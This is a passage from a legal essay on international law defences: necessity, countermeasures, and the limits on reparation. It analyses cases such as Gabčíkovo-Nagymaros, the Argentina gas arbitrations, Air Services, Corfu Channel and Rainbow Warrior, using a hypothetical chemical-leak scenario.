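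Hungary's plea also failed the requirement that the act be the *only way* to protect the interest. The International Court of Justice pointed out that Hungary could have regularly discharged gravel into the river below the dam to counter erosion, and treated river water for Budapest. Treatment would clearly have cost more, but the Court said this did not decide the matter. The International Law Commission likewise excludes the plea if another lawful method exists, even one that is "more costly or less convenient". It sets no upper limit on the cost, though at some price a method is surely no longer realistically available.

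The other ways to protect the interest include cooperating with other states and acting through international organisations. In the example of the leaking chemical tank, the night of unanswered phone calls matters because the downstream state could not have pleaded necessity for sending its engineers if the upstream government had answered and offered to send its own crew within the hour. The plea covers only what is strictly necessary, so the engineers would have to show that they could not reach the valve without demolishing the pumping station.

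The act must also not *seriously impair an essential interest* of the target state or of the international community. According to the Commission, the interest the acting state relies on must outweigh all other considerations on a reasonable assessment, not just in that state's own opinion. According to Sloane, this weighing is new. In the older law, a state's right to preserve itself took precedence over any injury to others.

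The wording of Article 25 is stricter than the Commission's explanation of it. Suppose a state opens a dyke on its neighbour's side of a river, flooding a town of ten thousand people to save a city of a million. The plea might succeed under the weighing test, but it fails under the literal wording because the flood seriously impaired an essential interest of the neighbour, however many people it saved. The article is therefore narrower than a general defence of choosing the lesser evil. It suits cases like the leak, where the target state loses a pumping station and suffers a brief intrusion. In the Hungarian case, the plea had already failed on other grounds before this condition came up.

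The fifth condition is that the *obligation itself does not exclude the plea*. Some treaties exclude it expressly, and others do so by implication, because the states that wrote them had already decided what the rule should require in an emergency. The law of war is the main example. According to *Necessity (as a defence)*, an entry in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross, this body of law allows the plea only where one of its own rules explicitly provides for it. A commander who bombs a hospital cannot invoke Article 25, whatever danger his country faces. The plea is separate from "military necessity", which is a limit or permission written into particular rules of war.

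Finally, a state cannot plead necessity if it *contributed to the situation*. Distress and force majeure are barred if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or combined with other factors. The International Law Commission deliberately worded the condition for necessity more categorically, although the contribution must be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". The Court held that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if a state of necessity had existed, because it had "helped, by act or omission to bring about" that state. Hungary had signed a protocol in February 1989 to speed up the work, and in early June it had undertaken to continue in the Gabčíkovo sector.

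This last condition is fair to an innocent target state but can be harsh on everyone else. Article 25 denies the defence to a government that ignored early warnings, even if that government is the only one still able to stop the disaster.

The Court found that both Hungary and Slovakia had breached their obligations and told them to carry out the treaty, taking account of what had happened since 1989.

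### Two verdicts on Argentina's collapse

A few years later, two arbitral tribunals applied the same conditions to nearly identical facts and reached opposite results. In the 1990s Argentina privatised its gas industry and allowed the companies to calculate their tariffs in US dollars and adjust them for US inflation. At the end of 2001 the country went through a bank run, deadly riots and a default on its public debt. An emergency law of January 2002 ended the peso's fixed exchange rate with the dollar, converted the gas tariffs into pesos at one peso to the dollar and stopped the inflation adjustments. The peso then lost most of its value.

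CMS and LG&E, two American energy companies with shares in Argentine gas firms, brought claims under the investment treaty between the United States and Argentina. Both tribunals found that Argentina had broken its promise to treat the investors fairly and equitably. In May 2005 the CMS tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity. In October 2006 the LG&E tribunal held that a state of necessity had existed from December 2001 to April 2003 and that Argentina was not liable for that period. Sloane notes that no tribunal before these arbitrations had upheld necessity because of a state's financial troubles. Francisco Rezek was one of the three arbitrators on both tribunals, so the change in arbitrators can explain only part of the difference between the rulings.

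The CMS tribunal called the crisis severe but found that it fell short of total economic and social collapse. The LG&E tribunal concluded that the crisis threatened the survival of the state, emphasising unemployment, poverty and the rapid succession of presidents.

The CMS and LG&E tribunals also described the act differently when they asked whether it was the only way to avert the peril. The CMS tribunal followed the Commission's strict reading and found that Argentina had other measures available. The LG&E tribunal accepted that Argentina could have drafted its recovery plan in several ways, but held that the crisis required an economy-wide response of some kind. The answer depends heavily on how broadly the tribunal defines the act. A government almost always has an alternative to converting particular tariffs at a particular rate, but it may have no alternative to adopting an emergency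 economic package.

The CMS tribunal held that years of government policy had contributed substantially to the crisis, even though outside events made it worse. The LG&E tribunal held that the investors had not proved such a contribution, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that a state pleading a defence must prove it.

The tribunals also differed over the treaty's own emergency clause, which allowed measures necessary to maintain public order or protect essential security interests. The CMS tribunal read the conditions of customary necessity into this clause, so Argentina's failure under Article 25 also defeated its argument under the clause. The LG&E tribunal relied mainly on the clause and used Article 25 only as support. It said that its analysis of Article 25 would not have established the defence on its own, which weakens LG&E as a precedent for Article 25.

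In 2007 a committee that reviewed the CMS award criticised this merging of the two tests. If the treaty's clause applies, the state has not breached the treaty, whereas Article 25 becomes relevant only once there is a breach. The committee considered the tribunal's reasoning a manifest error of law but lacked the power to annul the award for that error. Sloane has the opposite worry, that a state that fails the emergency test in a treaty might try again under Article 25 and get "two bites at the apple".

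The LG&E decision shows that a plea of necessity can succeed in an economic disaster. But two competent tribunals disagreed on almost every contested condition, so a government in a crisis can't rely on the plea with much confidence.

### Peremptory norms and the use of force

A plea that meets every condition in Article 25 still fails under Article 26 if the act violates a peremptory norm. According to the International Law Commission, one genocide cannot justify a "counter-genocide". The 1980 draft contained this bar in the necessity article, and the Commission later moved it to Article 26, which covers all six defences.

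Lawyers disagree about how far Article 26 excludes armed force. The Commission's 2001 list of peremptory norms includes the ban on aggression but not the ban on force as a whole. On a broad reading, the whole ban is peremptory, so an act that qualifies as unlawful force can never benefit from necessity. The Commission described the Charter's prohibition of force as peremptory in 1966, in its work on the law of treaties, and the International Court of Justice quoted that description in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment.

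On a narrower reading, only the prohibition of aggression is peremptory. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition calls aggression the most serious and dangerous form of illegal force, which implies that less serious forms exist. Roberto Ago, who was responsible for the 1980 draft on necessity, wanted to leave open the possibility that necessity could excuse some of them, such as limited border crossings to pursue an armed band or to neutralise a source of danger that threatened to spread into the acting state. The engineers' entry in the leak case would fit that description even if they had brought a few armed guards.

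But the narrower reading removes only one obstacle. The International Law Commission also writes that necessity is not intended for conduct that the primary rules already regulate, and gives the use of force as a particularly important example. The UN Charter has its own exceptions to the ban on force, and a general plea of necessity would add another that states did not agree to. The Commission says Article 25 does not address whether humanitarian intervention without Security Council authorisation may be lawful. When Belgium invoked necessity for its intervention in the Congo in 1960, the Security Council debated the intervention but did not discuss the plea as such.

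Vidmar argues that necessity should have a much wider role. His main example is an armed group that attacks one state from the territory of another, which is doing all it can to stop the group but failing. Self-defence justifies force against an attacker, but the host state has not attacked anyone, and treating it as the attacker would mean holding it strictly liable for the group's actions. Vidmar finds it more honest to say that the attacked state violates the host's rights when it crosses the border, and may then ask to be excused on grounds of necessity.

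He cites the *Caroline* incident of 1837 as historical support. British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. The two governments later agreed that an overpowering necessity could temporarily suspend the duty to respect another state's territory, but they did not agree on whether the British raid met that standard. The Commission also regards the incident as a case of necessity, but points out that the law on the use of force had a quite different basis at the time.

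Vidmar makes a good case that necessity describes such operations more accurately than self-defence does, but he does not show that the law allows the plea. His 2017 essay does not discuss Article 26, and an example from 1837 cannot show what states may do under the 1945 Charter. A state relying on necessity has a much stronger case if its operation stays below the level of force, and some governments now mention the plea for cyber operations of that kind.

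### Wrongfulness or responsibility

Under Article 25, necessity precludes the *wrongfulness* of an act. Taken literally, this means that a state whose plea succeeds has done nothing wrong. Ago understood the defences this way, explaining in a passage that Sloane quotes that the state "was not under any international obligation to conduct itself otherwise" in those circumstances. James Crawford, the rapporteur who guided the Articles to completion in 2001, suggested that necessity may instead preclude responsibility. The act would then remain a breach, but the state would not have to answer for it.

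The Hungarian judgment supports both views. The International Court of Justice wrote that a successful plea would not have meant that Hungary had complied with its obligations, only that it "would not incur international responsibility by acting as it did". Three paragraphs later, the Court described necessity as a ground for precluding wrongfulness. It did not explain the difference, and did not need to, because the plea failed.

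The choice between the two readings matters in practice, especially for states that help, because under the Articles a state that knowingly assists another state's wrongful act is itself responsible. Suppose a third country had lent the downstream government a helicopter to fly its engineers to the leaking tank. If necessity makes the mission lawful, the third country has not assisted a wrongful act. But if necessity only relieves the downstream state of responsibility, the mission is still a breach, and the third country may need an excuse of its own.

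The target state may take countermeasures only against a state that is *responsible* for a wrongful act, so a successful plea would probably rule them out on either reading. But Crawford's reading, under which a breach has taken place, makes it easier to explain why the acting state might still have to compensate the target state for its losses. It also gives the next government a weaker precedent for claiming a right to cross.

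Crawford's version is thus a complete form of mitigation, but under both versions the plea either succeeds fully or fails. If a state averts a disaster but overlooks a lawful alternative, even a slower and more expensive one, the plea fails. Article 25 then gives the state no partial relief for the harm it prevented, and any leniency has to come from the rules on remedies or from the restraint of other states.

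## Countermeasures: answering another state's breach

A state whose plea of necessity would fail may have another defence if the target state has broken the law. Few disputes between states reach a court, so the law lets an injured state put pressure on the wrongdoer directly. Under Article 22 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a valid countermeasure is not wrongful towards the state that committed the first breach.

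Lawyers used to call countermeasures reprisals, a word they now keep for acts in armed conflict. Countermeasures differ from *retorsion*, which is unfriendly conduct, such as recalling an ambassador or ending voluntary aid, that needs no defence because it breaks no obligation.

### From the first breach to the end of the response

Suppose the chemical tank in the earlier example is leaking slowly, and the upstream government has known for a month and done nothing. A treaty allows upstream barges to use the downstream state's seaport, but the downstream government wants to close the port to them until its neighbour deals with the leak. Articles 49 to 53 set out what the downstream government has to do.

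A countermeasure requires a prior breach by the upstream state, which here is probably its government's failure to exercise due diligence. The downstream state may direct its response only at that state. If closing the port also violated a treaty with a third country, the closure would still be wrongful towards that country. Traders who merely lose business have no complaint under international law unless the closure infringes their own rights.

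Before it acts, the downstream state must call on its neighbour to end the breach and repair the damage. It must also announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate, so that the other government has a chance to reconsider. Article 52 lets a state skip the announcement and the offer when it needs urgent measures to preserve its rights, but as worded it still requires the state to call for an end to the breach and for repair. The International Law Commission had in mind a wrongdoer that could withdraw its money from banks in the injured state before a freeze took effect.

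Article 50 rules out countermeasures that involve force or violate fundamental human rights, humanitarian bans on reprisals, other peremptory norms or the inviolability of diplomats and embassies. A state also cannot ignore a dispute settlement procedure that applies to the dispute. But it does not have to suspend the same kind of obligation that the other state broke, so it can answer pollution by suspending port rights. The Commission thinks a response in a closely related field is more likely to be proportionate.

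A countermeasure must aim to make the other state end its breach and make reparation, not to punish it. It must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. The port treaty stays in force throughout, and the downstream state must let the barges back in once the upstream state has stopped the leak and paid for the damage. If the leak has stopped but the two governments still disagree about payment, the downstream state must suspend the closure once the dispute is before a court that can bind them both, unless the upstream state obstructs the proceedings.

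States can give up this form of self-help by treaty. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, need authorisation from its Dispute Settlement Body before suspending trade concessions to a member that has failed to comply with a ruling.

### Pan Am's smaller aircraft

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. The arbitral award in *Case concerning the Air Services Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978) shows that a tribunal may have to judge this approximately.

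In 1978 the American airline Pan Am planned to fly from the US West Coast to Paris, moving its passengers in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727. The French aviation authority refused permission because the air treaty between France and the United States mentioned such changes of aircraft only on French or American territory. Pan Am flew anyway, and on 3 May French police surrounded the 727 at Orly airport and told the captain to return to London without letting anyone off.

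The United States proposed binding arbitration the next day. On 31 May, its Civil Aeronautics Board issued an order to stop Air France's three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris for as long as Pan Am could not fly its own route. The order was due to take effect on 12 July but never did, because the two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July.

The arbitrators held by two votes to one that Pan Am could change aircraft in London as long as the service remained continuous. They agreed unanimously that the United States had been entitled to act as it did, although the parties had asked for only a non-binding opinion on that question.

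Air France stood to lose its whole Los Angeles service because Pan Am could not change planes in London. In judging proportionality, the Arbitral Tribunal considered the principle at stake as well as the two airlines' losses, since the United States had built its air transport policy on similar agreements with many other countries. On that basis, it found that the American measures did "not appear to be clearly disproportionate". The arbitrators admitted that neither side had supplied enough evidence and that they had to be content with "a very approximative appreciation". Paul Reuter, the arbitrator on the French side, accepted their legal test but seriously doubted that the American measures met it.

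The award gives a state broad freedom to take countermeasures, even during negotiations, though that state must do everything it can to speed up any arbitration. But the arbitrators worried about escalation, and wrote that countermeasures should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". Article 51 is a little stricter. The Commission required a measure to be commensurate, rather than merely not disproportionate, because it feared that a negative test would leave too much latitude.

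### Acting on a mistaken accusation

The arbitrators wrote in the award that "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States", which could suggest that an honest belief in the other side's breach is enough to justify countermeasures. The International Law Commission rejects that reading. It points out that France had broken the agreement, so the arbitrators did not decide whether an unjustified belief would have been enough.

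The test under Article 49 is objective, and a state that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk. Suppose the downstream government closes its port and a tribunal later finds that the upstream authorities had taken every reasonable step to stop the leak. In that case, the closure was an ordinary breach of the port treaty. The downstream state owes reparation, and its neighbour could have taken countermeasures while the closure lasted.

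This rule discourages reckless accusations, but it is hard on a government that has to decide quickly on incomplete intelligence. The Articles do not give it a partial defence for a reasonable mistake.

### The diverted Danube

Hungary's plea of necessity had failed, so it violated the 1977 treaty by abandoning the joint dam project. In November 1991 Czechoslovakia began preparing a substitute scheme, known as Variant C, and in October 1992 it put the scheme into operation and diverted the Danube. The International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to start the preparations, but that Hungary's breach did not entitle it to operate the scheme unilaterally.

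The diversion met the first conditions for a countermeasure, because Hungary's breach was continuing and Czechoslovakia directed its response at Hungary. But it was disproportionate. In the passages that the International Law Commission quotes, the Court explained that Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared resource and so deprived Hungary of its right to "an equitable and reasonable share" of the Danube's natural resources. The diversion also continued to affect the ecology of the Szigetköz, the Hungarian land along the river.

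The Court started from a 1929 judgment about the River Oder, which held that all the states along a navigable river have equal rights to use it. It found that modern law had strengthened this principle for uses of rivers other than navigation. Hungary did not lose its rights in the river by breaking its promise to build its share of a dam system. As in the Air Services case, the judges considered the character of the rights as well as the size of the losses, but this time the character of the rights counted against the state that had responded to the breach.

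The Court did not rule on whether the diversion was reversible because it had already decided the point on proportionality. It did recognise that a countermeasure must be reversible, since its purpose is to induce the wrongdoer to comply. The diversion would have been hard to justify under that condition too, because wetland that has gone without water for years may not recover when the river returns, whereas an airline can resume its flights the day after a dispute ends.

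Hungary's earlier breach did not give Czechoslovakia a partial defence either. The distinction between preparing a measure and carrying it out is more helpful to a cautious state, because it can prepare its response while still negotiating.

### States that the breach did not injure

Another state is often better able to respond to a breach than the state that suffered it. Article 49 gives the right to take countermeasures only to an injured state. Other states may still invoke responsibility if the obligation breached is owed to the international community as a whole, or protects the collective interest of a group to which they belong. Lawyers disagree about whether those states may also take countermeasures.

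In 2001 the Commission left open whether states other than the injured state may take countermeasures. Article 54 preserves their right to take "lawful measures", a phrase the Commission chose to avoid implying that countermeasures were included. It had found some practice supporting such a right. After Argentina took control of part of the Falkland Islands in 1982, the members of the European Community, Australia, Canada and New Zealand imposed trade sanctions at Britain's request, some of which suspended Argentina's treaty rights. In 1998, during the Kosovo crisis, Britain banned Yugoslav flights immediately, although its aviation agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice.

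Neither example is easy to interpret. The countries that imposed sanctions on Argentina could point to a security exception in the main trade agreement, although it did not cover everything they did. Britain said that "on moral and political grounds" the Yugoslav president had forfeited his government's right to the notice period, which falls short of claiming a legal right to take countermeasures. The Commission concluded that the practice was sparse and that there was "no clearly recognized entitlement".

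Hofer (2025), in *Third-Party Countermeasures*, explains that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine revived the debate. Much of the recent practice is ambiguous in the same way as the older examples. The article *Countermeasures of Others* points out that some sanctions infringe no right of the target state, and that governments may not admit it when a sanction does. Sanctions that infringe no right are only retorsion, so they cannot show that states accept a right to do more.

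Governments have been more explicit about cyber operations. Delerue (2025), in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, examined their positions and found that eleven states had expressed a view on countermeasures by states that are not injured. Their views range widely:

- Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said in May 2019 that states could take countermeasures to support the direct victim of a malicious cyber operation. A few months later the French armed forces ministry wrote that collective countermeasures "are not authorised", according to Schack, who quotes both statements.
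- Canada also objects to their legality, as Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) note.
- New Zealand is "open to the proposition" that a victim may, in limited circumstances, ask other states for help in applying proportionate countermeasures. Schmitt and Watts (2021), in *Collective Cyber Countermeasures?*, place it between the two camps.
- Austria accepts countermeasures by other states against breaches of obligations to the whole international community, especially if the victim has asked for help. It adds that cyber activities would rarely breach such an obligation, according to the summary by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.
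- Costa Rica goes furthest, accepting countermeasures by other states in response to such breaches or whenever the injured state requests them.

The main argument for letting other states take countermeasures on a victim's behalf is that victims are often weak. A small country may have no means of answering a cyber operation by a large one, so its own right to take countermeasures does not protect it. Supporters can also point to collective self-defence, which lets allies help the victim of an armed attack. It seems odd that an ally may go to war for the victim but may not suspend a trade agreement for it. However, collective self-defence requires an armed attack and a request from the victim, while a countermeasure can answer a much smaller wrong. The Commission was already concerned that inequalities between states make countermeasures easy to abuse. A general right to enforce other states'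 claims would mostly benefit powerful governments, which could pick the claims that suit them.

The more cautious view is probably still the better account of the law. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, concludes that states have no right to take countermeasures in support of the victim if the breach has not injured them even indirectly. A breach indirectly injures a state when it violates an obligation that protects a common interest. Dias finds growing support for letting indirectly injured states take countermeasures, but there still seems to be too little evidence that they have a right to do so.

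Other states may help the victim take its own countermeasures if their help breaks no other rule. A third country could therefore lend the downstream state money to make up for lost port fees, but could not close its own ports to upstream barges if doing so would violate its own treaty.

### Why preventing harm is not enough

Under Articles 49 to 53, the legality of a countermeasure does not depend on how much harm it prevents. Suppose the upstream government had inspected the chemical plant properly and the tank cracked from a defect that nobody could have found. The poison in the river would be just as deadly, but without a breach the downstream state could not take countermeasures and would have to rely on necessity. If the upstream government instead missed a treaty deadline for sending pollution data, the downstream state could take a modest countermeasure even though nobody was in danger.

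The duty of due diligence only partly closes this gap. Under Article 14 of the same text, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event only when the event occurs, which is too late for countermeasures to prevent it. But a state can breach a separate duty to inspect or to warn before anything goes wrong. Another state's right to take countermeasures over unsafe AI development would therefore depend on whether the state responsible had such a duty and the development breached it.

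Even after a breach, the permitted response depends mainly on the injury suffered. If the tank has leaked a few barrels and engineers expect it to burst next week, the injury is still small. A tribunal could give some weight to the danger when it assesses the gravity of the breach, but under Article 51 a state may not measure its response by the disaster it hopes to prevent.

A countermeasure also works by leaving the decision to the wrongdoing state. Closing the port gives the upstream government a reason to mend the tank, but it would be useless if the poison were only hours from the city. Engineers who cross the border and shut the valve stop the leak themselves instead of inducing the upstream government to do so. Their action arguably serves one purpose of countermeasures, which is to end the breach, but this argument stretches the wording of Article 49.

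Permanent destruction is the hardest measure to justify as a countermeasure. The Commission accepts that some effects cannot be undone, and asks a state to prefer a reversible measure only when it can choose among several lawful and effective ones. But it also warns that inflicting irreparable damage could amount to punishment. Once a state has demolished a plant, it can no longer offer to restore it in return for compliance. If the demolition counts as a use of force, Article 50 rules it out as a countermeasure. Shutting the plant down in a way that lets its owner restart it later would be much easier to defend, provided the other state had committed a breach.

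## Reducing what is owed after a breach is found

Even if the acting state has no valid defence, a court can be lenient, because it decides which losses count and what form reparation takes. The best-known example is the International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949).

### Sweeping the Corfu Channel

In May 1946 an Albanian battery fired at two British cruisers in the channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, but missed. Albania insisted that foreign ships needed its permission to pass. Britain replied that international law gives ships a right of innocent passage through such straits, and on 22 October it sent four warships through, partly to test how Albania would react. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, the *Volage* struck another after taking her in tow, and forty-four British sailors died.

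Britain then announced that it would sweep the channel. Albania refused to allow this inside its territorial waters, and the international mine clearance board approved a sweep only if Albania agreed. On 11 November, the day before the operation, Albania protested again and proposed a joint commission to decide which waters counted as the channel. The British minesweepers swept the channel anyway, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers stationed to the west, and cut 22 moored mines.

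Britain admitted that international law does not in principle allow such an operation in another state's waters. It argued mainly that it had to secure the mines as evidence before the people who had laid them, or the Albanian authorities, could remove them. It presented this first as a right of intervention and later as self-help. The International Court of Justice rejected both. It called the supposed right of intervention "the manifestation of a policy of force" and said that in practice only the most powerful states would use such a right.

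The Court then named "extenuating circumstances" in Britain's favour. Albania had completely failed to carry out its duties after the explosions, and its diplomatic notes had been dilatory. But the Court said it still had to declare the violation "to ensure respect for international law". The judges held unanimously that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty, and that this declaration was itself appropriate satisfaction.

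It is hard to tell how much the extenuating circumstances reduced what Britain owed, because Albania ended up asking for very little. Its written pleadings had asked for an apology, but at the hearing its counsel said that the sweep had caused no damage and that he wanted only a declaration. The circumstances the Court named concern only Albania's behaviour. The Court did not count the clearing of a dangerous shipping route in Britain's favour, though Britain had not made safety its main argument.

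Britain gained more from the Court's use of the mines as evidence. The judges relied on the minefield even though an unlawful sweep had uncovered it, and concluded that nobody could have laid it without Albania's knowledge. In December 1949 the Court ordered Albania to pay £843,947, with no deduction for the sweep. Britain's breach therefore led to a public finding against it, but also helped it win its own claim. A government planning a similar operation might reasonably expect the legal consequences to be minor, at least if it damages nothing.

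### Two French agents on Hao

The Rainbow Warrior arbitration of 1990 shows how a defence can cover one part of a state's conduct while the rest remains a breach. In July 1985 French secret agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour. A photographer on board drowned. A New Zealand court sentenced two of the agents, Major Alain Mafart and Captain Dominique Prieur, to ten years in prison for manslaughter. After a ruling by the UN Secretary-General, France apologised, paid 7 million US dollars and took custody of the agents. It promised to keep them at a military base on Hao, a remote atoll in French Polynesia, for at least three years. Neither could leave unless both governments agreed.

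In December 1987 Mafart developed abdominal pains, and France flew him to Paris without New Zealand's consent for tests that doctors could not carry out on Hao. By 12 February 1988 a New Zealand doctor had found him fit to return, but France did not send him back. In May it also brought Prieur back to France, because she was pregnant and her father was dying.

France pleaded force majeure and distress. The arbitrators dismissed force majeure, because nothing had made it impossible to keep the agents on the island. They were willing to accept distress on three conditions:

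- there was an extremely urgent medical or similar emergency, which New Zealand promptly recognised or France clearly proved
- France tried in good faith to obtain New Zealand's consent
- France went back to complying as soon as the emergency was over

Mafart's evacuation met this test, so France did not breach the agreement by flying him out, but it did by failing to send him back after 12 February. The plea failed entirely for Prieur. France had shown no medical need to remove her urgently and had made no genuine effort to get New Zealand's consent, and her father's illness did not amount to distress.

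New Zealand wanted an order sending both agents back to Hao. A majority of the arbitrators held that the three years had run out in July 1989, so France no longer had an obligation they could enforce. New Zealand had not asked for money. The arbitrators declared that their public condemnation of France was appropriate satisfaction, and recommended that the two governments set up a friendship fund, with an initial contribution of 2 million dollars from France.

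The award is a useful model for a state that acts in an emergency, because it separates the hours when the emergency justified the act from the months when it no longer did. It is less useful as a model for remedies. Mafart had spent less than seventeen months on Hao and Prieur less than twenty-two, and France did not have to send them back to complete their terms, largely because the arbitration finished after those terms had expired. The remedy was small because of this timing and what New Zealand chose to claim, not because the arbitrators reduced it out of sympathy for France's reasons.

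### The rules that limit a remedy

The Articles on State Responsibility limit reparation in several ways, none of which depends on why the acting state broke the law.

The first ground for reducing what is owed is *causation*. Under Article 31, a state has to repair only the injury that its breach caused, so a tribunal has to ask what the injured state would have lost anyway. In the example of the leaking tank, suppose the tank would have exploded at noon and destroyed the pumping station that the engineers demolished at dawn. The acting state could argue that the demolition deprived the owner of only a few hours' use of the station.

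This rule comes closer than any other ordinary rule to giving credit for preventing harm, but only harm that the claimant would have suffered counts. The acting state owes the same amount for the station even if the explosion would also have poisoned the city downstream.

The International Law Commission found that a state generally owes compensation for the whole loss, even if the loss had a second cause, unless part of it can be separated by cause or the victim was at fault. Albania, for example, had to pay in full for the damage from the Corfu mines, regardless of who laid them. But an injured state cannot recover for damage that it could reasonably have avoided afterwards. If the plant's owner could have rented pumps but let his warehouse flood instead, the acting state does not owe compensation for the warehouse.

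A state may owe no compensation, even for a very serious breach, if the breach is not shown to have caused the harm. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. It awarded no money because the evidence did not show that Serbia would have averted the massacre if it had tried. The Court again treated its declaration of the breach as satisfaction.

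Article 35 spares a state from disproportionately burdensome restitution, but it affects only the form of reparation. Suppose that rebuilding the pumping station on its old site would cost 20 million euros because the leak has poisoned the soil, while the owner could buy an equally good one elsewhere for 2 million. The acting state could pay the 2 million instead. The Commission reserves this exception for grave disproportion and prefers the injured state's choice when the balance is unclear. The injured state still receives the value of what it lost, so the acting state saves only the extra cost of rebuilding on the old site.

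A court can most easily take extenuating circumstances into account under Article 37, on satisfaction, because it can choose the form of satisfaction and has no fixed scale for an affront to sovereignty. The limits on satisfaction also protect the acting state from vindictive demands, such as those that foreign powers made of China in 1900 after the Boxer uprising.

An older American case shows that a state may still owe satisfaction when most of the compensation is denied. In 1929 a US Coast Guard vessel sank the *I'm Alone*, a Canadian-registered schooner that smuggled alcohol into the United States during Prohibition. Two commissioners, one from each country, found the sinking unlawful. In 1935 they recommended that the United States apologise to Canada and pay it 25,000 dollars as amends for the insult to its flag, with separate sums for the captain and crew. They recommended no compensation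 for the ship or its cargo, because the people who actually controlled the vessel were mostly Americans.

Article 39, on the victim's contribution, applies to the injured state and to any person or company for whom it claims. The Commission has in mind a failure to take due care of one's own property or rights. Tribunals have no formula for the reduction and estimate a percentage. In MTD v Chile (2004), the arbitrators halved the damages of a Malaysian developer that had bought land near Santiago without properly checking whether zoning rules allowed it to build there. In Occidental v Ecuador (2012), another tribunal reduced damages by a quarter because the oil company had transferred rights without the government's approval.

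It is less clear whether Article 39 covers neglect that created the emergency. The owner who let his tank rust did not knock down the pumping station, but the engineers would never have come if he had maintained the tank, so a tribunal could treat his neglect as a contribution to his loss. The article's wording permits this reading but does not require it. If tribunals adopted it, Article 39 would become the broadest existing basis for reducing the remedy for harm-preventing breaches, though it would not reduce the remedy where neither the target state nor the owner had done anything wrong.

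### A claim for 100 million

To see how the limits combine, suppose the engineers can stop the leak only by flooding the whole chemical plant, and the owner loses machinery and stock worth 100 million euros. The downstream state pleads necessity, but the plea fails because the state overlooked a lawful alternative. The upstream state claims the full 100 million on the owner's behalf.

The evidence shows that the leaking chemicals would have ruined 30 million euros' worth of stock even if nobody had flooded the plant. The breach therefore caused a loss of 70 million. The tribunal also finds that the owner had let the plant's drains clog, which made the flood much worse, and it reduces the award by 40 percent for his negligence. The acting state owes 42 million:

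(100 − 30) × (1 − 0.40) = 42

The order of the steps matters. If the tribunal first took 40 percent off the full 100 million and then subtracted 30 million, it would award only 30 million, wrongly deducting 12 million of the ruined stock's value twice.

The acting state has avoided paying 58 million euros, and none of that reduction depends on the people the state saved. The reduction would be the same whether the flood had protected a village or a city of a million.

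### When a successful defence costs more

If the plea of necessity had succeeded, the downstream state might have had to pay more than 42 million, because Article 27 does not settle whether a state with a valid defence owes compensation. The International Law Commission did not specify when such a state must pay, and left the affected states to work out the terms.

The rules on reparation, including Article 39, apply to wrongful acts, and on the usual reading a successful plea of necessity means that the act is not wrongful. A tribunal could therefore award the whole loss caused by the flood, 70 million euros, without reducing it for the clogged drains. The acting state would then pay 28 million euros more than if its plea had failed. A sensible tribunal would probably apply a similar reduction by analogy, since it would be odd to make a state pay more for a lawful act than for an unlawful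 one, but Article 27 does not require it to do so.

A tribunal could also award nothing. The tribunals in the two arbitrations over Argentina's economic crisis also differed on this. The CMS tribunal said that necessity, even if proved, would not have removed Argentina's duty to compensate the investor. The LG&E tribunal accepted the plea and left the investors to bear their losses for the period of necessity. On those precedents, a state whose defence succeeded in the invented case could owe anything from nothing to 70 million.

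A well-known reason in national law for making a justified actor pay is that whoever gains from deliberately saving their own property at someone else's expense should pay for the damage. In 1910 the Supreme Court of Minnesota decided a case about a steamship that had stayed tied to a dock during a violent storm. The crew kept replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves damaged the dock by throwing the ship against it. The court thought the crew had behaved prudently, but it still made the shipowner pay the dock's owner 500 dollars because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock.

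A state may still prefer the defence, even if it has to pay more, because the target state cannot demand an apology for a lawful act or take countermeasures in response. If the tribunal instead finds a breach and reduces the remedy, the acting state may save money, but it has a ruling against it. The reduction lessens only its responsibility, as with the excuses that Vidmar describes, and the act remains unlawful. A government that expects to need the same defence again might willingly pay another 28 million euros to avoid such a ruling.

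### No discount for a good motive

No general rule of international law reduces reparation because the acting state meant well or prevented a greater harm. Reparation is meant to repair a loss, and the loss is the same whatever the state's motive. For the same reason, a bad motive does not justify punitive damages.

Judges can sometimes be lenient even without a rule that reduces what a state owes when its breach prevented a greater harm. They choose the form of satisfaction, and they have some freedom over the amount of compensation when the evidence is poor. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for unlawful conduct during the war there, although Congo had claimed more than $11 billion. The Court set overall sums for broad kinds of damage, partly on equitable grounds, because it could not calculate many of the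 losses precisely. A sympathetic court could use similar freedom to reduce what a state owes if it had prevented a disaster. But that state could not rely on this in advance, and the injured state would find it hard to challenge an unexplained reduction.

Criminal courts reduce consequences more openly. On 16 July 1995 Dražen Erdemović, a 23-year-old soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, took part in shooting hundreds of Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica at a farm near the village of Pilica. He said that he had refused at first, and that the others had threatened to shoot him along with the victims. He estimated that he had killed about 70 people. He confessed and pleaded guilty before the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which in 1996 sentenced him to ten years in prison.

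In October 1997 the appeal judges held, by three votes to two, that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people, but that a court may take it into account in sentencing. Two judges in the majority wanted the law to be clear that soldiers may not kill innocent people to save themselves, much as the English court had in the case of the cabin boy. Antonio Cassese, who dissented, would have allowed an acquittal in rare cases, particularly if the victims would have died whatever the accused did.

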